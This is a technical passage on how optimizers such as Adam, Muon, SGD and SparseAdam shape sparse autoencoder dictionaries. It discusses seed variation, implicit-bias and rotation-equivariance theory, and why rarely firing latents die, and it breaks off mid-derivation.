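Suppose someone trains one SAE with Adam and one with Muon, and 40% of their latents match. To tell whether the optimizer contributed to the mismatch, one also needs to know how many latents match between two Adam runs and between two Muon runs. If those overlaps are also about 40%, the optimizer has made no detectable difference. An optimizer that changes what the dictionary contains would make the overlap between an Adam run and a Muon run lower than the overlap between two runs with the same optimizer.

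Distinguishing an optimizer's effect from run-to-run variation requires several seeds per optimizer. One simple test is to shuffle the optimizer labels among the runs and count how often a random split gives as large a gap. With three runs for each of two optimizers, there are only ten distinct splits, so even the clearest possible result would arise by chance 10% of the time. With four runs each, there are 35 splits, and the probability falls to about 3%.

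Two runs with the same optimizer, starting weights and data order would be identical apart from numerical noise, so comparing them can't show how much dictionaries normally vary. Li's data-order pair is a better baseline. If Adam and Muon start from the same weights and their dictionaries overlap by 30% at a cosine of 0.9, changing the optimizer has altered the dictionary no more than reshuffling the data does. Shared starting weights can also make different SAEs look alike. Google DeepMind used one seed for its whole Gemma Scope collection of SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that this explains why another team could match latents so well between neighbouring layers.

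Testing individual latents would be more informative than comparing overall percentages. A latent that is stable in the sense of Gerasimov and colleagues has at most a 5% chance of being absent from a new run, and so at most a 1 in 8,000 chance of being absent from three independent runs. Their GPT-2 SAEs had about 8,550 stable latents each, so changing the seed alone should make at most about one of them disappear from all three. If dozens of latents that were stable under Adam were missing from three Muon runs, the seed would be a very unlikely explanation. However, establishing that a latent is stable takes many runs. A latent that reappears in all of five runs could still have only a 55% chance of reappearing in any given run.

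Even a clear difference in overlap may have an indirect cause. Longer training makes TopK dictionaries more alike, so an optimizer that converges faster can look more reproducible after the same number of tokens. Killing most of the latents also raises the overlap among the rest, as happened with the L2 penalty. AdamW shrinks the weights at each step, which resembles that penalty, so switching from Adam to AdamW could change the overlap in the same way. Researchers therefore need to compare optimizers at similar loss, L0 and number of living latents before attributing a difference in features to the update rule.

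## Which solution each optimizer prefers: the theory of implicit bias

When several solutions fit the training data equally well, the optimizer's update rule helps determine which one training reaches. An optimizer's tendency to reach certain solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias. Theorists have worked out this bias for some simple models, in which gradient descent, Adam and Muon reach different solutions with the same loss. Most of these results don't apply to SAEs because SAEs differ from those models. An argument about rotating the coordinates of the data does apply, and it implies that an SAE trained with Adam can depend on the coordinates used to write the activation vectors.

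### Steepest descent under three norms

SGD, the sign rule and Muon each take the steepest step under a different norm, or measure of size, and a short calculation shows why. A small step $\Delta$ changes the loss by about $\langle G, \Delta\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching entries in the gradient and the step, so steepest descent takes the step

$$\Delta = -\eta\,\arg\max_{\lVert D\rVert \le 1} \langle G, D\rangle$$

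Under the Euclidean norm, the product is largest when $D$ points along $G$, which is SGD's direction. Under the maximum-entry norm, each entry of $D$ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, whatever the others are, so the best choice is the sign of each gradient entry. Under the spectral norm, $D$ cannot lengthen any vector. If $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, the product equals $\sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i^\top D v_i$. Each $u_i^\top D v_i$ is at most 1, and $D = UV^\top$ makes them all equal to 1, so Muon's step is optimal.

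Adam fits this scheme only approximately. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (Jackson, 2023) explains when Adam becomes sign descent. As the batch grows, the measured gradient approaches the true one, and as the learning rate shrinks, the true gradient barely changes between steps. Adam's two running averages then settle at the gradient and its square, and dividing the first by the square root of the second leaves only the sign.

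### One data point, different answers

Suppose a linear model with weights $w$ must output 10 for the input (3, 1), and training minimizes the squared error starting from $w = 0$. Infinitely many weight vectors achieve this. The gradient is always a multiple of (3, 1), so gradient descent moves along that line and stops at (3, 1). Sign descent moves along (1, 1) and, with small enough steps, stops at (2.5, 2.5). Gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean length (3.16, compared with 3.54 for sign descent), while sign descent finds the solution with the smallest maximum entry (2.5, compared with 3 for gradient descent).

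The best-known theorems concern classification. Suppose we train a linear classifier on one positive example, (3, 1), with the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-w \cdot x})$. This loss never reaches zero, so the weights grow forever and only their direction converges. Gradient descent converges to the direction (3, 1) and sign descent to (1, 1). Both directions classify the training example correctly, but the new input (−1, 2) scores −1 with gradient descent's direction and +1 with sign descent's. Muon converges to the same direction as gradient descent here, because a model with one output has a weight matrix with one row, and the only singular value of such a matrix is its Euclidean length.

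With many data points, the solution depends on the margin. The margin of $w$ is the smallest value of $y\,(w \cdot x)$ in the dataset divided by the norm of $w$, where the labels $y$ are $\pm 1$. In the example, $w = (3, 1)$ has the larger margin under the Euclidean norm (3.16 against 2.83), and $w = (1, 1)$ has the larger margin under the maximum-entry norm (4 against 3.33).

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that if a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction with the largest Euclidean margin. This loss falls off exponentially, so as the weights grow, the points closest to the boundary contribute nearly all of the gradient. The weights end up as a weighted sum of those points, as in a support vector machine. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang,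 Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that Adam, when it uses the whole dataset at each step and a decaying learning rate, converges to the direction with the largest margin relative to the weights' largest absolute entry, rather than their Euclidean length. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) cites work by Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis and by Gronich and Vardi that finds Muon is biased toward the largest spectral margin.

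Training can take a very long time to approach these limits. Under gradient descent, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps, but the gap to the best margin shrinks only as $1/\log t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of a thousand but only halves the gap. For Adam with a learning rate proportional to $t^{-1/2}$, Zhang and colleagues prove a better guarantee. Their bound on the gap shrinks as $t^{-1/4}$, or by a factor of about 5.6 over the same range of steps.

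### Small gradients and small batches

Zhang and colleagues leave out $\epsilon$, the small constant in Adam's denominator, and this changes which margin Adam maximizes. In separable classification the gradients shrink toward zero, so any positive $\epsilon$ eventually dominates the denominator. Adam then divides every coordinate by nearly the same number and behaves like gradient descent, so earlier work concluded that it maximizes the Euclidean margin. Zhang and colleagues reply that people rarely train until the gradients are as small as $10^{-8}$.

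*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) reconciles the two results by working out how long each phase lasts. With a learning rate proportional to $t^{-a}$, where $a$ lies between 1/3 and 1, Adam's steps change from sign-like to gradient-like after a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)^{1/(1-a)}$. For $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and $a = 1/2$, that expression is about 340. At that point the classifier still has nearly the largest maximum-entry margin. Adam needs far more steps, a number that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$, to reach a Euclidean margin that no maximum-entry solution attains. The weight vector is already long by then and each new step is tiny, so its direction turns very slowly.

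This constant can also affect SAE training. The gradients in Gao and colleagues' SAEs were so small that Adam with the default $\epsilon$ would have behaved partly like SGD.

The solution Adam prefers also depends on batch size. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, analyzed Adam with one sample per step. Its denominator then averages the squares of single-sample gradients, which can stay large even where the gradients of different samples cancel out. When the entries of each data point all have the same absolute value, as in (2, 2, 2, −2), the entries of each sample's gradient do too, so Adam scales all coordinates alike. Baek and colleagues prove that one-sample Adam reaches the largest Euclidean margin on such data, while full-batch Adam reaches the largest maximum-entry margin on the same points. For general datasets, they analyze a simplified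 Adam and find that its limit depends on the data. Signum, by contrast, reaches the largest maximum-entry margin at any batch size if its momentum is close enough to 1.

Adam therefore doesn't have a single implicit bias. If two SAE studies both used Adam but with different batch sizes or values of $\epsilon$, their optimizers may have had different implicit biases.

### Rotations that leave the loss unchanged

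The margin theorems concern a single layer of weights, but an SAE has two, an encoder and a decoder. The simplest two-layer models are factored models, which learn a matrix as a product $W = UV^\top$. If $Q is any orthogonal matrix, then $(UQ)(VQ)^\top = UV^\top$, so rotating both factors together changes neither the product nor the loss. Singh asks whether rotating the starting weights this way changes the product that training reaches. An update rule is equivariant if the rotation never changes that product.

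Rotating the factors also multiplies both their gradients by $Q$. A rule $\Phi$ that uses only the current gradient is therefore equivariant if $\Phi(GQ) = \Phi(G)\,Q$. Singh proves, building on an earlier theorem by Villar and colleagues, that this holds exactly when the rule has the form

$$\Phi(G) = H(GG^\top)\,G$$

where $H$ may be any matrix that depends only on $GG^\top$. For gradient descent $H$ is a constant. For Muon without momentum it is $(GG^\top)^{-1/2}$, which sets all nonzero singular values to 1. Momentum does no harm, because averaging past gradients commutes with rotating them.

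Steepest descent is equivariant if its norm satisfies $\lVert MQ \rVert = \lVert M \rVert$ for every matrix $M$ and rotation $Q$. The Euclidean and spectral norms satisfy this condition because they depend only on singular values, which rotations preserve. The maximum-entry norm does not. For example, rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees reduces its largest entry from 1 to 0.71.

Adam is not equivariant to rotations in general because it squares each coordinate of the gradient separately. It is equivariant only to reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. Singh also tests scalar-Adam, which divides every coordinate by the same number, the square root of the average squared gradient. Rotation doesn't change that number, so scalar-Adam is rotation-equivariant.

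### Nine optimizers on one problem

To test whether this affects the solution, Singh planted a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 and gave each optimizer 462 random linear measurements of it. The matrix has 1,600 entries, so infinitely many matrices fit the measurements perfectly. The factors $U$ and $V$ were also 40 × 40, so the solution could have any rank, and they started with entries of about 0.001. Every run counted below reached a training loss under $10^{-7}$. Recovery error is the distance from the planted matrix divided by that matrix's size, and effective rank measures how many singular values contribute substantially.

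| Optimizer | Equivariant | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | yes | 0.000 | 2.95 |
| Gradient descent | yes | 0.131 | 4.51 |
| Scalar-Adam | yes | 0.201 | 5.43 |
| Shampoo | yes | 0.286 | 6.95 |
| Lion | no | 0.425 | 10.58 |
| Signum | no | 0.445 | 7.83 |
| RMSProp | no | 0.527 | 12.80 |
| Adafactor | no | 0.543 | 10.72 |
| Adam | no | 0.573 | 14.37 |

The two groups don't overlap even in individual runs. Each figure is an average over three seeds at the learning rate with the best recovery, and one can only choose that rate by knowing the answer. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 across learning rates that differed by a factor of 100, but Muon's depended heavily on the rate. It was 0.000 at the two largest rates Singh tried and 0.75 and 0.92 at the two smaller ones.

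Gradient descent does well because it learns large components first. From a small start, each component of the product grows at a rate proportional to its current size and to how steeply the loss falls as it grows. Suppose a simplified model has two independent components with target sizes of 1 and 0.5, both starting at one millionth. By Singh's formula, when the large one has reached 0.9, the small one is still at about 0.003. If a few large components can explain the measurements, the others stay near zero and the result has low rank. Adam disrupts this ordering because it takes large steps even in coordinates with small gradients.

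Muon grows all components at the same speed, so in the two-component model the small one is already complete when the large one reaches 0.9. Muon still recovers the planted matrix best, but this depends on the target having exactly low rank. Singh added a dense remainder outside the top three components and found that gradient descent overtook Muon once the remainder made up about 4% of the target's total squared size. At 25%, the errors were 0.73 for gradient descent, 0.75 for Muon and 0.78 for Adam, so most of the differences in the table had disappeared.

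### Step sizes, symmetry and the exceptions

Switching from Adam to scalar-Adam both restores the symmetry and gives all coordinates the same step size. Singh first blended the two optimizers using the denominator $(\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon)^p\,(\bar s + \epsilon)^{1-p}$, where $\hat v$ is Adam's separate estimate for each coordinate and $\bar s$ is the shared number. As $p$ fell from 1 (Adam) to 0 (scalar-Adam) in four steps, the recovery error fell from 0.570 to 0.459, 0.348, 0.260 and 0.201. A second variant used one shared number for each row of a factor, which restores the symmetry but lets step sizes differ between rows. Its error was 0.461, so restoring the symmetry closed about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam, and the uneven step sizes accounted for the rest.

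Rotating Adam's starting point, by contrast, changed the matrix it found by about a third of its size, over 12 problems with four random rotations each. Reordering coordinates and flipping signs moved the weights just as far but changed nothing beyond rounding error. The rotated runs recovered the planted matrix no worse on average (0.537 against 0.544). The random starting weights favored no direction, so no set of axes could be better than another on average. In this experiment, a rotation acts much like a new seed, changing which solution Adam finds but not how good it is on average.

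Equivariance also does not guarantee good recovery. Shampoo adds a damping constant to the matrices that rescale its gradients, and with that constant fixed it did worse than Adam at four of the five larger problem sizes that Singh tried, from 64 × 64 to 256 × 256. Another equivariant rule, which Singh built for this test, had an error of 0.61 on the original problem. Signum can recover the matrix even though it is not equivariant. Its error fell from 0.445 to 0.054 and then to 0.000 when Singh stretched the decay of its learning rate from 20,000 steps to 40,000 and then 60,000. Both this success and Muon's perfect score disappeared when a dense remainder was added.

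The grouping fit the remaining seven optimizers better. With ten seeds at each of the larger sizes, gradient descent, scalar-Adam and Muon always had a lower mean error than Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor.

### Real data, attention heads and adapters

Singh then hid most of the entries in four hyperspectral images, which record the brightness of each pixel in a hundred or more wavelength bands, and fitted factored models to the rest. At the same training loss and a very small learning rate, Adam's matrix differed from gradient descent's by 5% to 18%. Scalar-Adam's matrix differed from gradient descent's by at most 0.06%, and two gradient descent runs with different learning rates differed from each other by about 0.02% or less. Shrinking the learning rate further didn't close Adam's gap. But neither Adam nor gradient descent consistently predicted the hidden entries better when each used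 its best learning rate.

The same symmetry occurs inside transformers. An attention head's scores for pairs of tokens depend on its query and key matrices only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, so rotating both matrices together leaves every score unchanged. Singh trained two copies of a small transformer on identical data for addition modulo 47. These "twins" computed the same function at the start, but their heads were rotated relative to each other. After one step with Adam, their outputs differed by about 0.4%, roughly ten thousand times the difference between a control pair separated only by tiny noise. By the end of training, the twins' query–key products differed by 56%, although their accuracy was nearly the same. Twins trained with SGD or scalar-Adam did not diverge. Muon's twins diverged late in training, but so did its noise controls, so Singh attributes the divergence to rounding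 errors.

Adam's attention updates also had higher rank. At equal training loss, the effective rank of the change in $W_Q^\top W_K$ was 12.3 for SGD, 14.2 for scalar-Adam, 14.3 for Muon and 17.3 for Adam.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by adding a product $BA$ of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix, also has this symmetry. On a text task, the twin runs trained with Adam ended with products that differed by 28%, although their losses were almost identical. With SGD, scalar-Adam and Muon, the twin runs' products matched to within rounding error.

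Even so, the effect is much smaller than that of changing the random starting weights. Singh trained two models from scratch on text, using Adam and the same starting weights. Averaging their weights after aligning their heads raised the loss by 0.052 nats, compared with 1.72 nats for two models with unrelated starting weights.

### Rotating the data

Those experiments rotated internal coordinates, where no direction was special at the start. Data can have special directions, and then the choice of axes can also affect quality. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) studied a two-dimensional classification problem with one cluster of negative examples on the left and two clusters of positive examples on the right, one above the other. The ideal boundary between the classes is bent. Vasudeva and colleagues had already shown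 that a small ReLU network learns a straight boundary when trained with gradient descent, but a bent boundary closer to the ideal when trained with Adam.

DePavia and colleagues rotated the same data by π/32, less than six degrees. Gradient descent's boundary rotated with the data. Adam's boundary became straight and was further from the ideal than gradient descent's.

They also prove a theorem about sign descent, their stand-in for Adam. For rotations of up to 45 degrees, and clusters far enough apart relative to their spread, the gradients for each hidden unit's two weights have the same sign as each other at every step. Sign descent therefore pushes each unit's weights along (1, 1) or (−1, −1) throughout training, and the boundary becomes the line $x_1 = -x_2$ whatever the angle of the data. Smaller rotations require the clusters to be further apart. The π/32 case doesn't meet the theorem's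 conditions, so only the experiment supports it.

The problem is tiny and built to show the effect, but a more general step in the argument also applies to larger networks. For any ordinary feed-forward network, rotating the inputs is equivalent to rotating the weights, so an optimizer that is sensitive to rotated weights is also sensitive to rotated data.

### Rotating an SAE's activation vectors

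The same reasoning applies to an SAE. What follows is a derivation, not a measurement. Suppose we rotate every activation vector by an orthogonal $d \times d$ matrix $R$ and change the SAE's starting weights to match:

$$x' = Rx, \qquad W_{\text{enc}}' = W_{\text{enc}}R^\top, \qquad W_{\text{dec}}' = R\,W_{\text{dec}}, \qquad b_{\text{pre}}' = R\,b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder's input to each latent is $W_{\text{enc}}R^\top(Rx - Rb_{\text{pre}}) = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})$, the same as before. The same latents fire with the same strengths, so the L1 penalty and the TopK selection don't change. The reconstruction is $R\hat x$, and rotations preserve length, so $\lVert Rx - R\hat x\rVert = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert$ and the loss is identical.

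Its gradients rotate in the same way as the weights, to $G_{\text{enc}}R^\top$ and $R\,G_{\text{dec}}$. Each optimizer then does the following:

- SGD subtracts a multiple of the gradient, so the encoder becomes $(W_{\text{enc}} - \eta G_{\text{enc}})R^\top$, which is the unrotated run's new encoder times $R^\top$. The decoder works the same way, and the relation holds again at the next step.
- Muon's averaged gradient $M = U\Sigma V^\top$ becomes $MR^\top = U\Sigma(RV)^\top$ for the rotated encoder, so the step is $U(RV)^\top = UV^\top R^\top$. For the rotated decoder it is $R\,UV^\top$. Both are the original steps, rotated.
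- Adam and signum act on single entries, and in general $\mathrm{sign}(G_{\text{enc}}R^\top) \neq \mathrm{sign}(G_{\text{enc}})R^\top$. The two runs separate at the first step.

With SGD or Muon, rotating the final dictionary back by $R^\top$ gives the same dictionary as the unrotated run, apart from rounding. This holds even if decoder directions are rescaled to length 1, because rotation doesn't change lengths. But Muon is designed for matrices, so a researcher using it would probably train the biases with Adam. That would break the symmetry for $b_{\text{pre}}$, which does rotate, but not for $b_{\text{enc}}$, which has one entry per latent and doesn't. Preprocessing that rescales each coordinate of the activation vectors separately would break the symmetry for every optimizer.

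How much Adam changes the direction of a single step depends on how the gradient is spread over the coordinates. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the sign rule turned the strong pattern by only 8 degrees. In 512 dimensions, the angle between a gradient and its sign vector is about 37 degrees if the gradient's entries resemble Gaussian noise, and nearly 90 degrees if a single entry dominates.

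We can infer little from these angles about the dictionary at the end of training. If the loss had only one minimum, up to the order of the latents, and training reached it, Adam would find the same dictionary in any coordinates. SAE dictionaries vary between seeds, so at least one of these conditions evidently fails, and the coordinates could matter. Rotating them might still change the dictionary no more than a new seed does, as in Singh's rotated runs. The effect could be systematic if the activation vectors have special axes, as DePavia and colleagues' clusters do. To distinguish these cases, one could train several Adam SAEs on the original vectors and several on rotated ones, rotate the second group's dictionaries back, and look for latents that appear in every run of one group and in none of the other.

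The language model has a similar symmetry. Jackson points out that rotating the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream, and adjusting every layer to match, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. SGD keeps the original and rotated networks equivalent throughout training, but Adam does not. No experiment accompanies this argument either, but it gives one reason why the coordinates of an Adam-trained model might not all be alike, which would make the axes matter more for an SAE trained on that model.

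### Why the latents have axes of their own

The recovery errors in the table can't be assumed to carry over to SAEs, because SAE latents are nonlinear. An SAE's decoder and encoder resemble the two factors in Singh's models, and the comparison would be sound if the latents were linear, since rotating the latents among themselves would then leave the reconstruction unchanged.

ReLU and TopK remove that freedom. Suppose two latents receive the inputs (2, −1). ReLU turns these into (2, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 90 degrees, they become (1, 2), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (2, −1). The decoder then receives −1 instead of 0 for the second latent, so it produces a different reconstruction. With TopK and $k = 1$, the original inputs also become (2, 0), but rotating by 45 degrees, keeping the largest entry and rotating back gives (1.5, −1.5). The L1 penalty depends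 on the axes too.

With decoder directions of fixed length, the SAE's loss has only one exact symmetry on the latent side, which is reordering the latents. Adam is equivariant to reordering, so it doesn't break that symmetry. A dictionary with more latents than dimensions should usually span the whole activation space, so the goal is to get its individual directions right rather than to make it low-rank. Gradient descent's tendency to learn large components first may have some counterpart in SAEs, such as learning frequent features before rare ones, but Singh's theorems don't establish this.

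### Where SAE training departs from the margin theorems

The margin theorems assume a linear classifier, data it can separate perfectly, and a loss that keeps falling as the weights grow. An SAE has two layers with a nonlinearity between them. It has no classes to separate, so it has no margin. Its squared reconstruction error generally reaches its minimum at finite weights, and the usual training recipe fixes the length of every decoder vector.

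The result for squared error, that gradient descent from zero finds the shortest solution, looks closer to the SAE setting but also doesn't apply, because it requires that many weight vectors fit the data exactly. Li's SAEs trained on about 6,000 numbers per weight and didn't fit them exactly. When different SAE dictionaries have nearly equal losses, they make errors of similar size rather than all fitting perfectly. SAEs also start from random weights instead of zero. They train for a limited time on small random batches, and under these conditions Adam can lose its maximum-entry bias even in the linear case.

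We therefore shouldn't predict that Adam gives SAEs dictionaries with small maximum entries, or that Muon gives them dictionaries with large spectral margins. The rotation argument doesn't depend on these premises. It holds at every step, at any batch size and with any number of active latents, as long as the loss treats all directions in activation space alike.

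## How optimizers treat latents that rarely fire

When an SAE latent fires on nothing in a batch, the main loss gives it no gradient, so SGD does not update it at that step. An optimizer that keeps running averages may still move it, and may also take a much larger step the next time it fires. Both effects depend on how rarely the latent fires, so the optimizer can influence how well an SAE learns rare features and how many of its latents die.

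### One firing in a thousand steps

Suppose a latent fires once every $N$ steps, and one of its weights has gradient $g$ when the latent fires and zero otherwise. SGD without momentum moves the weight by $\eta g$ at each firing and not at all in between. With a momentum of 0.9, SGD moves it by $\eta g$, then $0.9\,\eta g$, then $0.81\,\eta g$ and so on, for a total of $10\,\eta g$. Nine tenths of that movement comes after the gradient has returned to zero, a problem that *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (Bricken, Davies et al., 2023) calls stale momentum. A latent that fires at every step also moves by $10\,\eta g$ per firing, so momentum delays the movement without giving rare latents more of it per firing than frequent ones.

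Adam also divides by $\sqrt{v}$, which has a much longer memory. Let $N = 1{,}000$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, ignore $\epsilon$, and wait until the pattern has repeated often enough for the averages to settle. Just after a firing,

$$m \approx 0.1\,g, \qquad v = \frac{0.001\,g^2}{1 - 0.999^{1000}} \approx 0.00158\,g^2, \qquad \frac{m}{\sqrt v} \approx \frac{0.1}{0.040} \approx 2.5$$

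Adam therefore moves the weight by about $2.5\eta$ at the firing step. At each later step $m$ shrinks by 10% but $\sqrt v$ by only 0.05%, so the movements shrink by about 10% each time and add up to about $25\eta$. Only a tenth of this happens at the firing step itself. The same calculation for other firing rates gives:

| Fires once every | Adam, movement per firing | Adam, average per step | SGD, average per step (always firing = 1) |
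|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1η | 1η | 1 |
| 10 steps | 3.2η | 0.32η | 0.1 |
| 100 steps | 9.8η | 0.098η | 0.01 |
| 1,000 steps | 25η | 0.025η | 0.001 |
| 10,000 steps | 32η | 0.0032η | 0.0001 |

Under SGD, a latent that fires once in 1,000 steps learns 1,000 times more slowly than one that always fires, but under Adam it learns only 40 times more slowly. In a run of fixed length, Adam can therefore learn rare features that SGD would have barely begun to learn. The drawback is that a single batch determines a movement of $25\eta$ before any other batch can correct it. If the gradient changes sign from one firing to the next, the weight jumps back and forth by that amount, whereas for a latent that always fires, opposite gradients largely cancel in Adam's moving average.

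The constant $\epsilon$ can reduce the jump. If $g$ is $10^{-7}$, the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ is larger than $\sqrt v$, and the total movement falls from $25\eta$ to about $7\eta$. With the 16 times smaller $\epsilon$ that Gao and colleagues used in many runs, the total movement would be about $22\eta$, or about three times as much as with the default.

### How rare a latent has to be

The relevant measure is how often a latent fires per batch, and batches are large. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, gives a batch size of 4,096 tokens. At that size, a latent that is silent for 1,000 batches between firings fires on only about one token in 4 million. The unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, or about seven times per 4,096 tokens. Stale momentum is therefore unlikely to explain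 most of the run-to-run variation in dictionaries.

This matters for latents that are nearly dead. A latent is usually counted as dead after 10 million tokens without firing, or about 2,400 batches of 4,096 tokens. Larger batches reduce the problem. The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, recommends batches of 2,048 or 4,096, while the January 2025 issue recommends 32,768. With a batch of 32,768, a latent that fires on one in 4 million tokens fires every 125 steps or so, and Adam moves it by about $11\eta$ per firing instead of $25\eta$.

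### How a large step can kill a latent

If an update overshoots and makes a latent fire too strongly or too often, the latent still gets gradients that can correct the error. But if the update pushes the latent's input below the firing threshold on every token, the latent no longer gets gradients from the main loss to correct it.

Anthropic's April 2024 recipe scales activation vectors to an average length of $\sqrt d$, so their entries are typically about 1 in size, and suggests a learning rate of $\eta = 0.00005$. On a single token, the gradient of an encoder row is a multiple of the activation vector $x$. If a rare latent fires on similar vectors each time, Adam shifts every entry of its encoder row by $25\eta$, in the direction set by the sign of the matching entry of $x$. For $d = 4{,}096$ and entries that look like Gaussian noise, the absolute values of the entries sum to about 3,300,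 so the latent's input on such a token changes by $25 \times 0.00005 \times 3{,}300$, or about 4. If about 50 latents share the reconstruction, a typical firing strength is around 9, so a weakly firing latent could stop firing after one bad batch. For a latent that fires at every step, the input would change by only 0.16 per step. But Anthropic reports that less than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training with this recipe, so this must be uncommon or reversible there.

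Bricken, Davies and colleagues observed the deaths directly, though in image classifiers rather than SAEs. They trained a TopK network with one hidden layer on the CIFAR-10 image dataset while gradually lowering $k$. After $k$ reached its final value, neurons kept dying for the rest of training under Adam and RMSProp (which is essentially Adam with $\beta_1 = 0$). None died under SGD with momentum. Plain SGD also avoided the problem, unless its learning rate was too low for the neurons to move toward the data before $k$ fell. An ordinary ReLU network trained with Adam or RMSProp lost up to 95% of its neurons with little effect on accuracy.

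Their measurements also help separate the effect of drift during silence from that of the jump on reactivation. RMSProp has no momentum in the numerator, so it never moves a silent neuron, but it killed neurons as Adam did. SGD with momentum moves silent neurons and killed none in this test. The researchers therefore attribute the deaths mainly to the jump, which comes from the slowly decaying denominator. They reproduced the jump with a single weight and $\beta_2 = 0.99$. After a silence, a gradient of 0.2 produced a step of 10 under RMSProp and 1 under Adam, before scaling by the learning rate. Adam then kept moving the weight in the same direction for many steps.

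The effect depended on the data. Adam and RMSProp left no dead neurons in pretraining when the training data was compressed image embeddings instead of raw pixels.

### Near-identical latents with another cause

Some rarely firing latents have a different origin. In the wide SAEs that Anthropic trained in 2023, most latents ended up in a cluster that fired on the order of once per 10 million tokens. Their encoder rows were nearly identical, but their decoder directions looked random. The shared encoder direction reappeared with different seeds, which would normally suggest that it was a property of the model.

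In the February 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic attributes the cluster to the L1 penalty, which suppresses latents before their decoder directions become useful. Whenever such a latent fires, its gradient pushes its firing strength down. The SAE subtracted a learned bias from the activation vectors before encoding them, which left some weakly active neurons with a nearly constant nonzero value. Encoder weights on those neurons can act as an extra negative bias, so the gradient pushed all the suppressed latents in the same direction. Adam's large steps for rare latents may have sped this up, but Anthropic's explanation doesn't depend on the optimizer. The case also shows that a direction can recur across seeds and still be a product of SAE training.

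### Setting beta1 to zero

The simplest way to stop the drift is to set $\beta_1 = 0$, so that Adam uses only the current gradient in the numerator. In the worked example, the weight then moves only at the firing step, by $\eta g/(0.040\,g)$, or about $25\eta$, which is almost the same total as before. If the jump is what kills latents, as Bricken, Davies and colleagues believe, this setting should help little.

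Anthropic recommended setting $\beta_1$ to zero in early 2024, and *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) did so, reporting a slight improvement. Anthropic withdrew this and several other recommendations in the March 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, having no longer seen meaningful gains from them after other changes and some bug fixes. Anthropic's April 2024 and January 2025 recipes both use 0.9. *Gemma Scope* used zero, so the best-known public SAEs include some trained with each setting. These teams judged the setting mainly by its effect on training, which leaves open whether it changes the dictionary.

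### SparseAdam

SparseAdam addresses both the drift and the jump. It updates a weight and its two running averages only when the weight has a nonzero gradient. In the worked example, the averages don't decay between firings, so $m$ settles at $g$ and $v$ at $g^2$, and the weight moves by $1\eta$ per firing however rare the firings are. Bricken, Davies and colleagues doubted that SparseAdam would prevent the jump, but freezing $v$ does prevent it in this example once the averages have settled. Learning is slower, however, because a latent that fires once in 1,000 steps moves a twenty-fifth as far as it would under Adam.

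In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried it on SAEs for attention outputs, the vectors that an attention layer adds to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, these vectors lie mostly in a subspace with far fewer than the 4,096 available dimensions, so a latent that starts in a random direction points partly toward a region with almost no data. Their main remedy is to start every latent inside the subspace spanned by the 768 directions with the most variance.

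That was enough with 32,768 latents, $k = 50$ and ordinary Adam. The figures are averages over three seeds. The error is normalized, and lower is better.

| Training method, all with Adam | Dead latents | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 16,144 | 0.334 |
| TopK with auxiliary loss | 55 | 0.322 |
| TopK with subspace initialization | 4 | 0.317 |

The optimizer became important at a million latents. Standard training left 87% of them dead. Subspace initialization with Adam reduced this share but still left many dead, and replacing Adam with SparseAdam brought it below 1% and gave the lowest error of all the methods. This comparison nearly isolates the optimizer's effect, since the initialization stayed the same. The learning rates were tuned separately, to 0.00004 for Adam and 0.00006 for SparseAdam. The result doesn't show how SparseAdam would perform from a standard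 initialization, and the gain may not extend to the residual stream, where latents die less often.

With the optimizer held fixed, the share of dead latents still varied widely with the layer and the sparsity level. For SAEs with 65,536 latents and $k = 32$, 94% of latents were dead on the attention output of layer 7, 61% on the residual stream after layer 15, and 1.35% on the residual stream after layer 23. Raising $k$ to 128 cut the share after layer 15 from 61% to 0.44%. Outlier dimensions can also leave latents dead from the start. A comparison of optimizers on one layer may therefore be a poor guide to another.

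### Muon and signum

Developers at EleutherAI report that they fixed dead latents by training SAEs with Muon or signum, or by lowering $k$ gradually during training. They also report that the two optimizers cut training time by about half. These reports are informal and don't include dead-latent counts. In a later trial with several stacked TopK layers, dead latents still multiplied with Muon as layers were added, and bringing them down to about 3% required a lower learning rate. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) gives some support to the claim about speed, reporting up to five times faster convergence with Muon than with Adam for a related kind of autoencoder.

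Muon's formula suggests why it might spare rare latents. Let $M$ be the averaged gradient of the encoder, with one row $m_i$ per latent. As long as $M^\top M$ is invertible, Muon's step for latent $i$ is

$$-\eta\, m_i\,(M^\top M)^{-1/2}$$

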